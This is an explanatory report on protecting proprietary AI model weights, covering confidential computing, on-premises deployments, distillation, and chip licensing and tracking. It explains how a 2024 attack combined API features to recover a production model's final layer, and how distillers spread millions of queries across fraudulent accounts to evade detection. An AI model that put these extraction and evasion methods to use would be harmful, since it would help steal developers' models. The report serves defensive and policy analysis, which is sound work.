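In *SparSEEty*, Jo, Park and colleagues (2026) recovered both prompts and answers from a server that saves time by skipping inactive neurons. Skipping makes the server's memory accesses depend on the text it is processing. Watching 100 neurons was enough, and it slowed the server by only 3.7% to 7.2%. But the attacker needs a copy of the base model's weights beforehand, so the attack threatens someone who runs a public model on private data but doesn't help a thief steal secret weights.

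The chip makers leave this problem largely to software developers. According to *TDXRay* (2026), Intel replied to the research that software inside the TEE can mitigate the attack if developers follow its guidance, while AMD considers the techniques known and out of scope. Hornetz and colleagues object that developers lack practical tools even to assess such leaks. *SparSEEty* shows how an optimisation can create a side channel that plain matrix multiplication does not have, so a model owner should review the serving software again after each change made for speed.

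### Recovering weights from answers

Someone who can only send questions to a model may try to recover its weights or train another model to behave like it. Recovering weights is much harder, but Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered one layer of models that OpenAI was selling (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024).

The last layer of a language model turns a list of h internal numbers into a score for each of the l tokens it could produce next:

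scores = W · g(p)

where p is the prompt, g(p) the h internal numbers and W the layer's weights. There are far more scores than internal numbers. LLaMA 7B, for example, calculates 32,000 scores from 4,096 numbers. However many prompts an attacker tries, the lists of scores can vary in only h independent ways. Once the attacker has collected more than h complete lists, counting those independent ways gives h, the width of the model. The same lists also give W, apart from an unknown h × h matrix that mixes its columns.

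OpenAI's interface showed customers the probabilities of only the most likely tokens, but it also let them raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. Customers could combine these two features to reconstruct the complete lists of scores.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
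| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI had permitted the experiment and confirmed that the widths were correct. OpenAI and Google, whose PaLM-2 was also vulnerable, then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. A simple defence is to forbid customers from using both features in the same request, which makes the attack ten times as expensive.

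In a model the size of LLaMA 7B, this layer would hold about 131 million weights, or 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover the layers behind it and no immediate practical use for the one they had recovered. Qaiss and colleagues note that the attacks that do recover networks from their answers rely on high-precision arithmetic and work only on relatively small or simple networks. A TEE would not have stopped the 2024 attack, because the attack used scores that the model returned through the normal customer interface.

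### Copying a model's behaviour

In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's outputs so that it learns to do the same things. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes it as a cheap way to pass abilities from a large model to a smaller one. AI companies routinely distill their own models. Distillation becomes adversarial when someone does it to another company's model without permission.

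On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude on an industrial scale, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. According to Anthropic, they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi K3, for over 3.4 million, and DeepSeek for over 150,000. The companies concentrated on abilities such as coding, reasoning and software tool use.

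Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a congressional committee that month. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Anthropic says it identified each company with high confidence, partly from request metadata. It does not quantify how much distillation improved their models.

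Commentators often call distillation theft, but LawAI argues that the word is inaccurate because the distiller never downloads the weights and the model remains a black box. A distilled copy is a new model with its own weights, and it resembles the original on the kinds of question the distiller asked. The original's owner never encrypted the copy's weights, so withholding a key or ending a lease would not disable it.

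A device lock controls where the original weights can run, so it doesn't stop someone from distilling the model on approved hardware with a valid lease. Moving the model to a customer's premises may also make distillation harder to detect. Anthropic found the campaigns by looking for patterns across many accounts on its own service, but in NVIDIA's architecture the model owner has no access to the operational logs. A customer's machine answering ten questions a second could get through the 13 million in MiniMax's campaign in about 15 days, and the owner would see only routine lease renewals.

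### Limiting what a model gives away

Limiting each account's use does little to stop distillers who spread their queries across thousands of accounts. Anthropic's figures imply an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy honest customer could easily exceed. Anthropic therefore looks for coordinated behaviour across accounts, shares its findings with other companies and has tightened checks on the types of account that distillers exploited most.

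On a customer's own machine, a lease could cap the total number of answers. But a company whose 10,000 employees each ask 20 questions a day would also reach 13 million answers in 65 days. The model owner would have to judge from the customer's size whether the total was suspicious, or ask to see some of the traffic.

Model owners can also reveal less with each answer. Hiding the probabilities defeats attacks that depend on them and makes imitation more expensive. For classifiers in a TEE that return only a final category, Yuan and colleagues describe copying through queries as about as expensive as training a new model. A language model's written answers contain much more to learn from than a category does. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer step by step, which produced training material that the answer alone would not have.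 Anthropic is working on ways to make answers less useful for distillation without making them worse for customers, but the owner cannot hide the answers.

*Beyond Attestation* (Das, 2026), a proposal to the internet standards body IETF, would control the release of a model's more revealing outputs, such as detailed probabilities or internal values. Das points out that attestation usually takes place when a session starts and does not establish whether a particular piece of information may leave later. Under the proposal, the machine can calculate sensitive outputs but holds them back until it has checked who asked for them, where they would go and how much that party has already received. If the request is within the limit, the machine deducts it from the remaining allowance and releases the information. Like a stored lease, the allowance needs protection against rollback.

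The check must also cover every route out of the machine, including debugging tools and direct connections between chips, which a quota in the public interface alone would leave open. The design could have restricted the probabilities that made the 2024 attack possible. It would not have stopped the campaigns Anthropic described, which used ordinary answers, and Das explicitly makes no claim that it prevents distillation from such answers.

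The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that expires after six months unless its author renews it. Its only author, Sangam Das, is an independent inventor. In *Sangam Das' Statement about IPR related to draft-das-rats-frontier-model-extraction* (2026), Das disclosed a related patent application of about 8,600 pages and offered to license any claims that an adopted standard would require, possibly for a fee. No patent office had yet granted the claims.

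When someone copies a model through its ordinary answers, the owner has to rely mainly on detection, contracts and the law. In April 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. According to CNAS (2026), the act would direct the US government to identify, punish and deter this kind of copying, known as adversarial distillation.

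## Who uses hardware-bound models, and at what cost?

Despite these weaknesses, AI companies have begun to place proprietary models in their customers' buildings. Much of the demand comes from organisations that cannot send their records elsewhere. According to Infobae's *AWS permitirá ejecutar Claude dentro de los centros de datos* (2026), the Turkish bank Akbank must keep its systems and data in the country, and many Brazilian law firms need to keep client data in their own data centres. Other customers distrust the model's maker. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) cites reports that NVIDIA, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton restricted their use of Anthropic's models after the company changed its data retention policy.

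### Gemini and Claude on customers' premises

Google made its Gemini models generally available for air-gapped sites on 27 August 2025 and released a preview for sites with an internet connection, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). Both versions run on Google Distributed Cloud, the company's system for running its services in other organisations' data centres.

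In the connected version, the customer buys and maintains a server of a type Google has certified, while Google supplies and manages the software, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*. The certified machine is a Dell server with two Intel Xeon Platinum 8592+ processors and eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs. The customer sends Google the server's identification details, and a Google technician visits to install the software.

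Gemini then runs in confidential virtual machines that must stay in contact with Google. Google Cloud warns that if the connection fails for more than 30 minutes, the machines shut down until the connection returns. In effect, each machine keeps renewing a 30-minute lease. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* describes the design as protecting both the model's weights and the customer's prompts.

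A determined customer might still get the weights out, because the server is on its own premises and the certified processors belong to the Intel generation from which Chuang and colleagues extracted attestation keys in TEE.fail. Knowing each server's identity doesn't prevent this, since the customer can open the server Google trusts. Google limits what a thief could gain by listing only one model for this version, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lightweight model from 2025.

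Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Anthropic announced a different arrangement on 2 December 2026. Wheatley's *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (2026) reports that customers can run Claude in their own data centres through AWS AI Factories, including the Fable models in a limited number of regions. Amazon's *New AWS AI Factories transform customers’ existing infrastructure into high-performance AI environments* explains that AWS installs and runs its own equipment in the customer's building, while the customer provides the space and electricity. OpenAI's models are coming to the same system, according to Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026).

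AWS promises "zero operator access" through Nitro v7, the newest version of its hardware for isolating workloads, which means neither AWS nor Anthropic should be able to see the customer's prompts, answers or files. The weights are also protected in a more ordinary way, because AWS runs the machines and the customer never downloads the model. ENTER.CO's *Claude en centros de datos* reports that AWS says the system meets Anthropic's security requirements, and Infobae says Nitro v7 was one reason Anthropic agreed. Neither outlet describes a defence against a customer who opens the machine's case.

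Wheatley says Akbank already uses the service, but Infobae lists it among the organisations that want to use it. Infobae also says the Brazilian oil company Petrobras is still exploring whether the service makes technical and economic sense.

### Services and tools

Cohere, a Canadian AI company, protects customers' data on servers the customers don't own. On 16 September 2026 it added confidential computing, at no extra charge, to Model Vault, which gives each customer a dedicated copy of Cohere's models. The customer, rather than the model owner, checks the server. As Cohere's *Remote Attestation* explains, a program on the customer's side checks evidence from the server's CPU and GPU before sending anything, and encrypts each request so that only the attested machine can read it.

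GitLab's coding assistant can use models from Privatemode, a service that runs them in confidential hardware and so keeps the customer's source code from the provider (GitLab, 2026).

By contrast, OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest "protects the model from the customer", the company's Imran Siddique told Help Net Security. Model owners can also buy the parts of such a system separately. For example, Spectro Cloud keeps GPU servers in the state that attestation expects, while its partner Fortanix checks the evidence and releases the keys. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes work with the Tinfoil project to protect both weights and data, but as an exploration, not a supported product.

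| Offer | Status | Protects the model from the customer? | Protects the customer's data from the provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, air-gapped | Available since August 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini, connected | Preview from August 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude on AWS AI Factories | Announced December 2026 | Yes, mainly because AWS runs the machines | Yes |
| Cohere's encrypted Model Vault | Available since September 2026 | The customer never has the machine | Yes |
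| Privatemode for GitLab | Offered since August 2026 | The customer never has the machine | Yes |
| Weight Custody Manifest | Developer preview, September 2026 | Yes | Not its purpose |
| Red Hat and Tinfoil | Exploratory, October 2025 | Yes | Yes |

(For Gemini, the entries give the purpose that Google and NVIDIA state, not the result of an independent test.)

### How much speed is lost

NVIDIA advertises confidential inference at up to 98% of unprotected speed. Its engineers tested Qwen 3.5, a model with 397 billion parameters, on the company's B300 GPUs with between 4 and 256 simultaneous requests, using serving software with patches written for confidential mode. When prompts and answers were both 1,024 tokens long, throughput (tokens produced per second) fell by 2.0% to 7.5%, or 4.9% on average. With prompts of 8,192 tokens, it fell by 1.0% to 3.6%, or 2.8% on average. The advertised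 figure is therefore close to the best case.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, by two Confidential.ai employees, shows how much the patches matter. For Mozilla, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) benchmarked an older GPU on Google's cloud in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*.

| Who measured | Hardware and software | Model | Throughput lost |
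|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | B300, patched | Qwen 3.5, 397 billion parameters | 1.0% to 7.5% |
| Confidential.ai | Eight B200s, patched | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion | About 3% |
| Confidential.ai | One B200, patched | Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | Usually under 1%, at worst 6.5% |
| Confidential.ai | One B200, unpatched | Qwen 3, 8 billion | 34% to 39% |
| Mozilla | One H100 | Mistral, 7 billion | 15.0% |
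| Mozilla | One H100 | Qwen 3, 30 billion | 17.5% |

Wang and colleagues report losses of 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the protected speed. The losses in the table are relative to the unprotected speed, as in the other two tests. Wang and colleagues did not measure the causes, so the older GPU and the serving software may both have contributed. Users also waited 22% to 28% longer for the first token. With protection, the larger model reached its maximum throughput at about 32 simultaneous requests instead of 40, so a test under light load would have understated the loss. The researchers suggest starting with 15% to 25% spare capacity.

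To replace 100 unprotected GPUs, an operator would need 104 at a loss of 3%, 122 at 17.5% and 164 at 39%.

### Why small jobs lose more

The GPU's arithmetic runs at almost full speed in confidential mode. Most of the delay comes from communication. To produce a token, the CPU sends the GPU a long series of commands, and encrypting the command channel adds about 12 microseconds to each. In one of Confidential.ai's tests, a 9-billion-parameter model answered eight requests at once. Each step, which produced one token per request, needed about 185 commands:

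185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

Without protection, the step took 4.5 milliseconds, so the 2.2-millisecond delay cut throughput by a third. The delay hardly changes when the GPU handles more requests at once, so if a larger batch took 20 milliseconds per step, it would cut throughput by only about 10%.

The serving software can also record a series of commands and send the whole series to the GPU at once. In an artificial test with 181 commands per step, confidential mode made each step take 2.41 times as long when the CPU sent the commands separately, but only 1.04 times as long when it sent them together.

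Normally, the GPU starts on the next token while the CPU is still collecting the last one. With unpatched software in confidential mode, the GPU had to wait for the copy to finish, which accounts for the 34% to 39% loss. A patch that moves the copying to a separate worker thread removed nearly all of that loss.

Transfers of data from the CPU to the GPU slow down much more than the arithmetic does, because a single processor core encrypts the traffic for each GPU. In one measurement, the transfer rate fell from 51.6 gigabytes per second to 3.5, although others in the same paper reached about 10. At the lowest rate, loading a 38-gigabyte model takes 11 seconds instead of 0.7. This delay hardly matters if it happens once at start-up, but it recurs on a server that keeps switching between models or that stores some of the weights in the CPU's memory because they don't fit on the GPU.

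When several GPUs share a model, they also encrypt the traffic between them, which slows that connection by 10% to 18%. Most of this traffic holds up the computation while the model reads the prompt, so the delay is a smaller share of the total time when the answer is long. On eight B200s with 1,024-token prompts, the slowdown was 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens and 1.1% for answers of 2,048. An application that sorts documents into categories would probably slow down more than one that writes reports. Training on eight GPUs was 10% to 13% slower with the recommended settings.

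### Updates, outages and repairs

Approving new measurements after every software update takes work. Cohere does this work for its customers by publishing a signed policy for each version. On AMD servers, the program on the customer's side downloads the new policy and installs it after verifying the signature. A customer that wants to review each version itself has to do so before the program accepts the policy.

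On Google's connected system, a two-hour internet failure would shut the model down for at least an hour and a half. The customer must also subscribe to an Intel certification service, which adds another supplier. On Cohere's Intel servers, Intel issues attestation tokens that are valid for only a few minutes, so a long outage at Intel could prevent new connections. NVIDIA says that attestation usually happens only at start-up and adds nothing to the time each request takes. Checking only at start-up reduces overhead, but it leaves the model's owner without a lease.

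Each Google deployment consists of one server. A customer that wants the model to stay available if that server fails would have to buy and register a second.

Faults are also harder to diagnose. NVIDIA switches off its GPU profiling tools in confidential mode because detailed timings could reveal secrets, so engineers must find the cause of a slow service from measurements taken outside the GPU. Confidential mode also blocks direct network transfers into GPU memory, so data moving between machines takes a slower route through the CPUs. This is a drawback for models, such as Kimi K3, that are too large for one server.

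### RAND's security levels

How much of this expense is worthwhile depends on who might steal the weights. RAND's 2024 report describes five security levels, which differ in the attackers a developer should be able to stop. The chief executive of Irregular, formerly called Pattern Labs, co-wrote the report. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* says the report identified 38 distinct attack methods and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each one.

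| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Organised cybercriminals and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those agencies |

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published on 25 August 2026, is a detailed plan for the middle level. It proposes 262 security controls against 31 attack methods that RAND considers highly feasible. A company should be able to introduce the controls step by step in six to twelve months.

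RAND adapted the controls from NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a general catalogue for information systems. That catalogue includes an optional control for keeping cryptographic keys in a hardware-protected store (SC-28(3)), but SL3 does not necessarily require it. In a separate guide to AI security, RAND recommends hardware-based encryption of stored weights. This protects the weights if a disk is stolen, but it is much weaker than releasing the key only to an attested machine. RAND's 2024 report strongly recommends TEEs for the two levels above SL3. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) begins to set out requirements for the highest level, at which data centres would have to withstand states whose methods are years ahead of published research.

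Placing a model on customers' premises makes even SL3 harder to reach. A developer that installs its weights at 50 companies has 50 more buildings to secure, and those companies' employees become potential insiders. Organised criminals could easily afford the equipment for the TEE.fail attack and bribe a technician to install it. At this level, a TEE therefore has to be combined with many other controls, including guards and staff checks.

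### What customers object to

A customer that runs a sealed program on its own servers cannot see what the program does. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* acknowledges that the workload may contain malicious code or try to break into the host. Cohere addresses this by keeping the weights secret but opening the software that runs them. According to its documentation, the source code is public and the builds are reproducible, so outsiders can check the approved measurements. At the September launch, Kerner described publishing the full serving software as a plan.

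This works well for customers worried about secret logging, provided someone competent reads the code and its later versions. But customers can't tell from the serving code how Cohere trained the model or whether the model has hidden faults.

Dependence on the owner is harder to solve. *Build for the Off Switch*, a newsletter post written after the withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026, advises businesses to treat frontier models as a supply that can be interrupted and to keep substitutes ready. Moving the model on site does not remove this dependence. Thoughtworks' *Model sovereignty is not about owning the model* distinguishes between who can see a computation, who can stop it and who can change it. The new on-premises services hide the customer's data from the provider, but the provider can still stop or change the model. Google's version shuts down if it loses its connection. AWS manages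 and updates its on-premises system through an AWS region outside the customer's site, according to GIGAZINE's *AWSがAnthropicやOpenAIのAIモデルをオンプレミスで提供開始*. An owner may also retire a model for its own reasons. Thoughtworks notes that one leading provider will shut down two model families in January 2027.

For the owner, being able to stop the model is part of what makes it safe to ship. An owner could promise notice before retiring a model or grant a longer lease to cover outages, but it cannot promise to ignore a government's order.

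### Open weights instead

A customer that downloads an open-weight model doesn't have to renew a lease or wait for a key broker. Forlini (2026) reports in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* that more companies are turning to such models because they want guaranteed control of their data. *Unlocking the Weights*, a guide by the law firm Cooley, says a main advantage of these models is that they can run entirely inside the company's own systems.

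In return, the customer also has to secure and maintain the system, monitor its use and add its own safeguards against harmful answers. Cooley warns that the supplier may offer no compensation if an answer infringes someone's copyright or causes harm. The licence can also restrict commercial use or forbid training a competing model.

Cost may decide who uses hardware-bound models. GitLab, which sells an alternative, warns that companies running their own models need scarce hardware and specialist staff, and that their models still trail the best ones by months. Thoughtworks adds that a company with its own hardware pays the same however much it uses the model, so halving the use doubles the cost of each answer. The same is true of a certified Gemini server, which the customer also has to buy.

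A customer has little reason to accept a locked model for routine work that an open model does well. A locked model makes more sense when the customer needs a closed model's abilities but cannot send its data elsewhere. In Thoughtworks' research, 78% of companies used at least two model families, so they have a fallback if an owner withdraws one.

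## What changes when the chip itself needs a licence?

A company that downloads an open-weight model can run it without a key, and so can a thief who has copied a closed model's unencrypted weights, but both still need chips. Some researchers and politicians have therefore proposed that AI chips should stop working without a current licence, whatever model the owner loads. A regulator would issue the licences, mainly to make smuggled chips useless and to prevent dangerous training runs.

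### One theft, two kinds of lock

Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for Kimi K3. If every suitable accelerator required a licence, thieves who obtained readable weights for a closed model of that size would need 64 licensed chips to run it.

| Situation | Lock on the model | Licence on the chip |
|---|---|---|
| The thief has only the encrypted file | Keeps the weights unreadable | Makes no difference |
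| The thief has readable weights and unlicensed chips | Makes no difference | Stops the chips |
| The thief has readable weights and licensed chips | Makes no difference | Makes no difference until the licences run out |
| An honest customer's permission lapses | Stops one model | Stops all work on the chip |

A chip licence therefore helps most against a thief who can't get licensed chips, such as an organisation that relies on smuggled ones. A thief who rents time from a licensed cloud company could run the stolen model there until somebody noticed. The last row shows the risk of this wider reach, since a mistake or an outage at the regulator could stop every program that uses the chip.

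### Petrie's offline licence

Earlier reports had proposed offline licensing in general terms. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) worked out the simplest version, which a chip maker might be able to deliver as a firmware update. The chip needs no permanent connection, because a licence is a small file that the chip's owner can carry to an isolated site. The file contains a number of clock cycles (the ticks that pace a chip's work), a single chip's identifier, a licence number and the regulator's signature.

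When the chip starts, it goes through these steps:

1. It looks in its storage for an unused licence.
2. It checks that the identifier is its own, that the allowance is reasonable, that the signature matches the regulator's public key, and that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
3. If the licence passes, the chip permanently records the number and adds the cycles to its allowance. If not, it reports an error and refuses to compute.
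4. As it works, it subtracts the cycles it uses. When none are left, it halts and looks for another licence.

The signature prevents counterfeit licences, the chip identifier stops an owner from using one licence on multiple chips, and the licence number stops the owner from using the same licence twice on one chip.

These checks depend on three hardware features. Firmware verification makes the chip start only software that its maker has signed, since the owner could otherwise install a version without the licence check. Rollback protection keeps a one-way record of the oldest firmware the chip will accept, so the owner can't reinstall a signed version that predates licensing. Secure storage that survives a loss of power holds the chip's identifier and the record of used licences.

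NVIDIA's product brief for the H100 mentions firmware verification and rollback protection. Petrie infers that the chip has some secure storage, because rollback protection requires it, but does not know how much of it is free.

### How long should a licence last?

Without a record of used licences, a chip would accept the same one after every restart. Ordinary flash memory is too easy to roll back, so Petrie suggests fuses inside the chip, which the chip can burn but not restore. A chip may have only tens or hundreds of fuses to spare.

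Petrie's example licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles. On a chip running at 2 billion cycles per second, it lasts:

10<sup>15</sup> / (2 × 10<sup>9</sup>) = 500,000 seconds ≈ 5.8 days

If the chip has 100 spare fuses and burns one per licence, it can use 100 licences in its lifetime. At 5.8 days per licence, the fuses would run out after about 19 months. To keep the chip working for five years, each licence would have to last about 18 days, or 3.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> cycles. After the regulator stopped issuing licences, a chip with none in reserve could keep running for up to 18 days, and for 9 on average.

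A chip loses the rest of its licence when it loses power, so a server that restarts every week would burn a fuse every week and run out of fuses in under two years, however large its licences were.

Using a new challenge at each start, as in the air-gapped leases described earlier, would remove the need to record used licences, but the owner would have to contact the regulator after every restart.

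Owners might also save up licences in case the regulator later stops issuing them. An owner with ten unused 18-day licences could keep a chip running for another six months. To prevent this, the regulator could refuse to issue more licences without an attestation that the chip has used its earlier ones. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests adding a real-time clock so that unused licences expire on a set date. The clock would again raise the problem of keeping trusted time on a machine its owner controls.

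### Guarantees that can change

Petrie's licence switches a whole chip on or off. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more selective system called flexHEG. It puts the AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through this processor, which can encrypt the data, sign statements about the chip's work and block that work if its rules require it.

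The rules could require a licence only for computations above a certain size, or allow the chip to run only near approved locations. The guarantee processor could also combine the chip licence with a model lock by encrypting a model's weights before they leave the enclosure, so that only certain other enclosures could decrypt them. If the owner had trained the model on such chips, thieves would find it much harder to get readable weights.

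Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring each guarantee processor to install a firmware update at regular intervals, for example every three months, and to stop the AI chip if it misses one. The update works as a lease on the chip and also delivers security fixes and new rules. The power to change the rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states voting together. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists a reliable real-time clock among the guarantee processor's requirements.

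If someone tampers with the enclosure, a circuit erases the secrets inside, including the key that signs statements. It could also permanently disable the AI chip by burning out fuses. The circuit is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

### How close is any of this?

An August 2024 memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, rates flexHEG's components on the technology readiness scale, which runs from 1 (basic principles) to 9 (proven in use). The ratings range from 2, roughly a concept on paper, to 6, a prototype that works in realistic conditions. The goal was for every component to reach at least 7, with convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version was feasible, but expected early versions to compromise on security and on how sophisticated the rules could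 be.

In a review based on a workshop with specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy, O'Gara and colleagues call research on licensing AI chips "nascent". Some of the parts already exist. Intel sells licences that unlock extra functions on its server processors, and AI chips count their operations. But users can reset those counters, so a licensing scheme would need protected ones.

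Tamper protection needs more work. Much of the existing research concerns smart cards and small controllers, whereas an AI chip draws hundreds of watts and its enclosure has to let the heat out. False alarms are another difficulty. If each enclosure in a cluster of 100,000 chips gave one false alarm per century, the cluster would have about 1,000 a year, or nearly three a day. Few operators would accept a system that destroyed a chip at every alarm.

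Petrie's simpler design could come sooner. In 2024, Petrie guessed that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six, though chip makers had not published the details needed for a firm estimate. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues consider the wider aim of letting states check one another's computing. They judge that nobody could verify compliance with rules on data-centre computation today, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible.

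### The argument over kill switches

Supporters of chip licensing point to evidence of smuggling. In March 2026, the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that chips would be worth less to smugglers if they shut down in unauthorised places. It presents this measure as a supplement to export controls and does not claim that it would be perfectly secure.

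Supporters also argue that if a new AI system turned out to have dangerous abilities, a regulator could delay licences while it investigated. They say rival states could use the hardware to check that each was keeping to an agreement. Chip makers might benefit too, in their view, because governments that trusted the mechanism could allow sales they now forbid.

The main objection is that a chip that needs permission to run contains a kill switch. An intruder who stole the regulator's signing key could issue counterfeit licences, and one who disrupted the licensing system could stop legitimate work on a very large scale. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, perhaps two-thirds of an approved group. This makes counterfeiting harder, but lets any bloc of more than a third block licences by refusing to sign.

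The objection about trust applies even if the system is secure. After the United States forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, foreign customers had reason to worry about American control over a few models. An American licence on the chip would extend that worry to everything they run on it. O'Gara and colleagues recall the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s with a back door for government access to voice messages. Concerns about privacy and security flaws kept it from wide adoption. To avoid a repeat, Petrie and colleagues want the flexHEG design to be fully open source, so that every party can inspect it.

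These objections are much weaker against location tracking, which need not give anyone the power to stop a chip. In 2025, Reuters reported that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, was planning a bill to track chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting. TrendForce, summarising the report, says that preventing chips from starting would be technically harder than tracking them.

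### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which Foster co-sponsors, focuses on tracking. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says the draft avoids mandatory kill switches and prohibits features that could disable a chip without due process. The draft leaves stronger measures, such as slowing chips down, to a later study.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad. The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, including periodic audits at the customer's site. Rehman objects that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move chips before they arrive.

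The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill that month and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster said in November that NVIDIA's representatives had privately responded "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that they put nothing in writing and that NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says working prototypes of location checks already exist on H100 chips. Trade associations want tests at global scale first. The Fund calls this a catch-22 because the associations also oppose the deployment that such tests would need.

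The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring on advanced AI chips sent abroad, but it would not make the chips stop working without a licence. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on 3 December 2026 the last congressional leader whose approval was needed agreed to attach the Act to the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century.

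### How a location check works

The most demanding option in the bill is a "ping". A server in a known place sends the chip a random challenge, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that takes 10 milliseconds must come from within:

(10 / 2) × 200 = 1,000 kilometres

Several servers can narrow down a chip's location by timing its replies. The owner can delay a reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster than light. Real internet routes are slower and less direct than a straight path at light speed, so the estimates are rough, which matters most near borders. If the system assumes typical internet delays, the owner might also use a faster private line to make the chip seem closer.

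The check fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and puts it in a device at the approved address. That device can then respond to the check while the real chip runs elsewhere. Researchers have extracted attestation keys from server processors.

In *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), CSET considers pings combined with physical inspections the most practical approach. It expects the cost to be significant but manageable, and expects the method mainly to give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs. It also warns that the method's serious shortcomings have received too little attention.

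NVIDIA has introduced its own tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. Customers install an open-source program that reads data from their GPUs and sends it to NVIDIA's cloud service. Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the program can't disable a GPU, and that NVIDIA designed it this way to head off fears of back doors and kill switches.

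The software was voluntary at first, so a smuggler could decline to install it. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to get official partner status. On 30 November, NVIDIA made the software compulsory for all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* says that the software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, and that NVIDIA will also inspect customers' sites but has announced no penalties for refusing. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that there is no timetable yet, and that the cryptographic check of a GPU's identity works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on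 the older Hopper, which includes the H100.

### Chips outside the system

Tracking and licensing are both hard to apply to chips already sold. NVIDIA alone shipped about 3.76 million data-centre GPUs in 2023, according to an estimate that O'Gara and colleagues cite. An owner who expects to lose a licence has a strong reason not to install firmware that requires one. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of warranties and future purchases, but this would not persuade someone who bought smuggled chips. The problem shrinks as old chips wear out or become too slow, which O'Gara and colleagues assume takes around three years.

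Other chips may never enter the system. A Chinese manufacturer has no reason to build in an American licence, and several large technology companies now design their own accelerators. O'Gara and colleagues would exempt gaming GPUs to protect ordinary users' privacy, but they also mention 2023 reports of assembly lines converting gaming cards for AI data centres.

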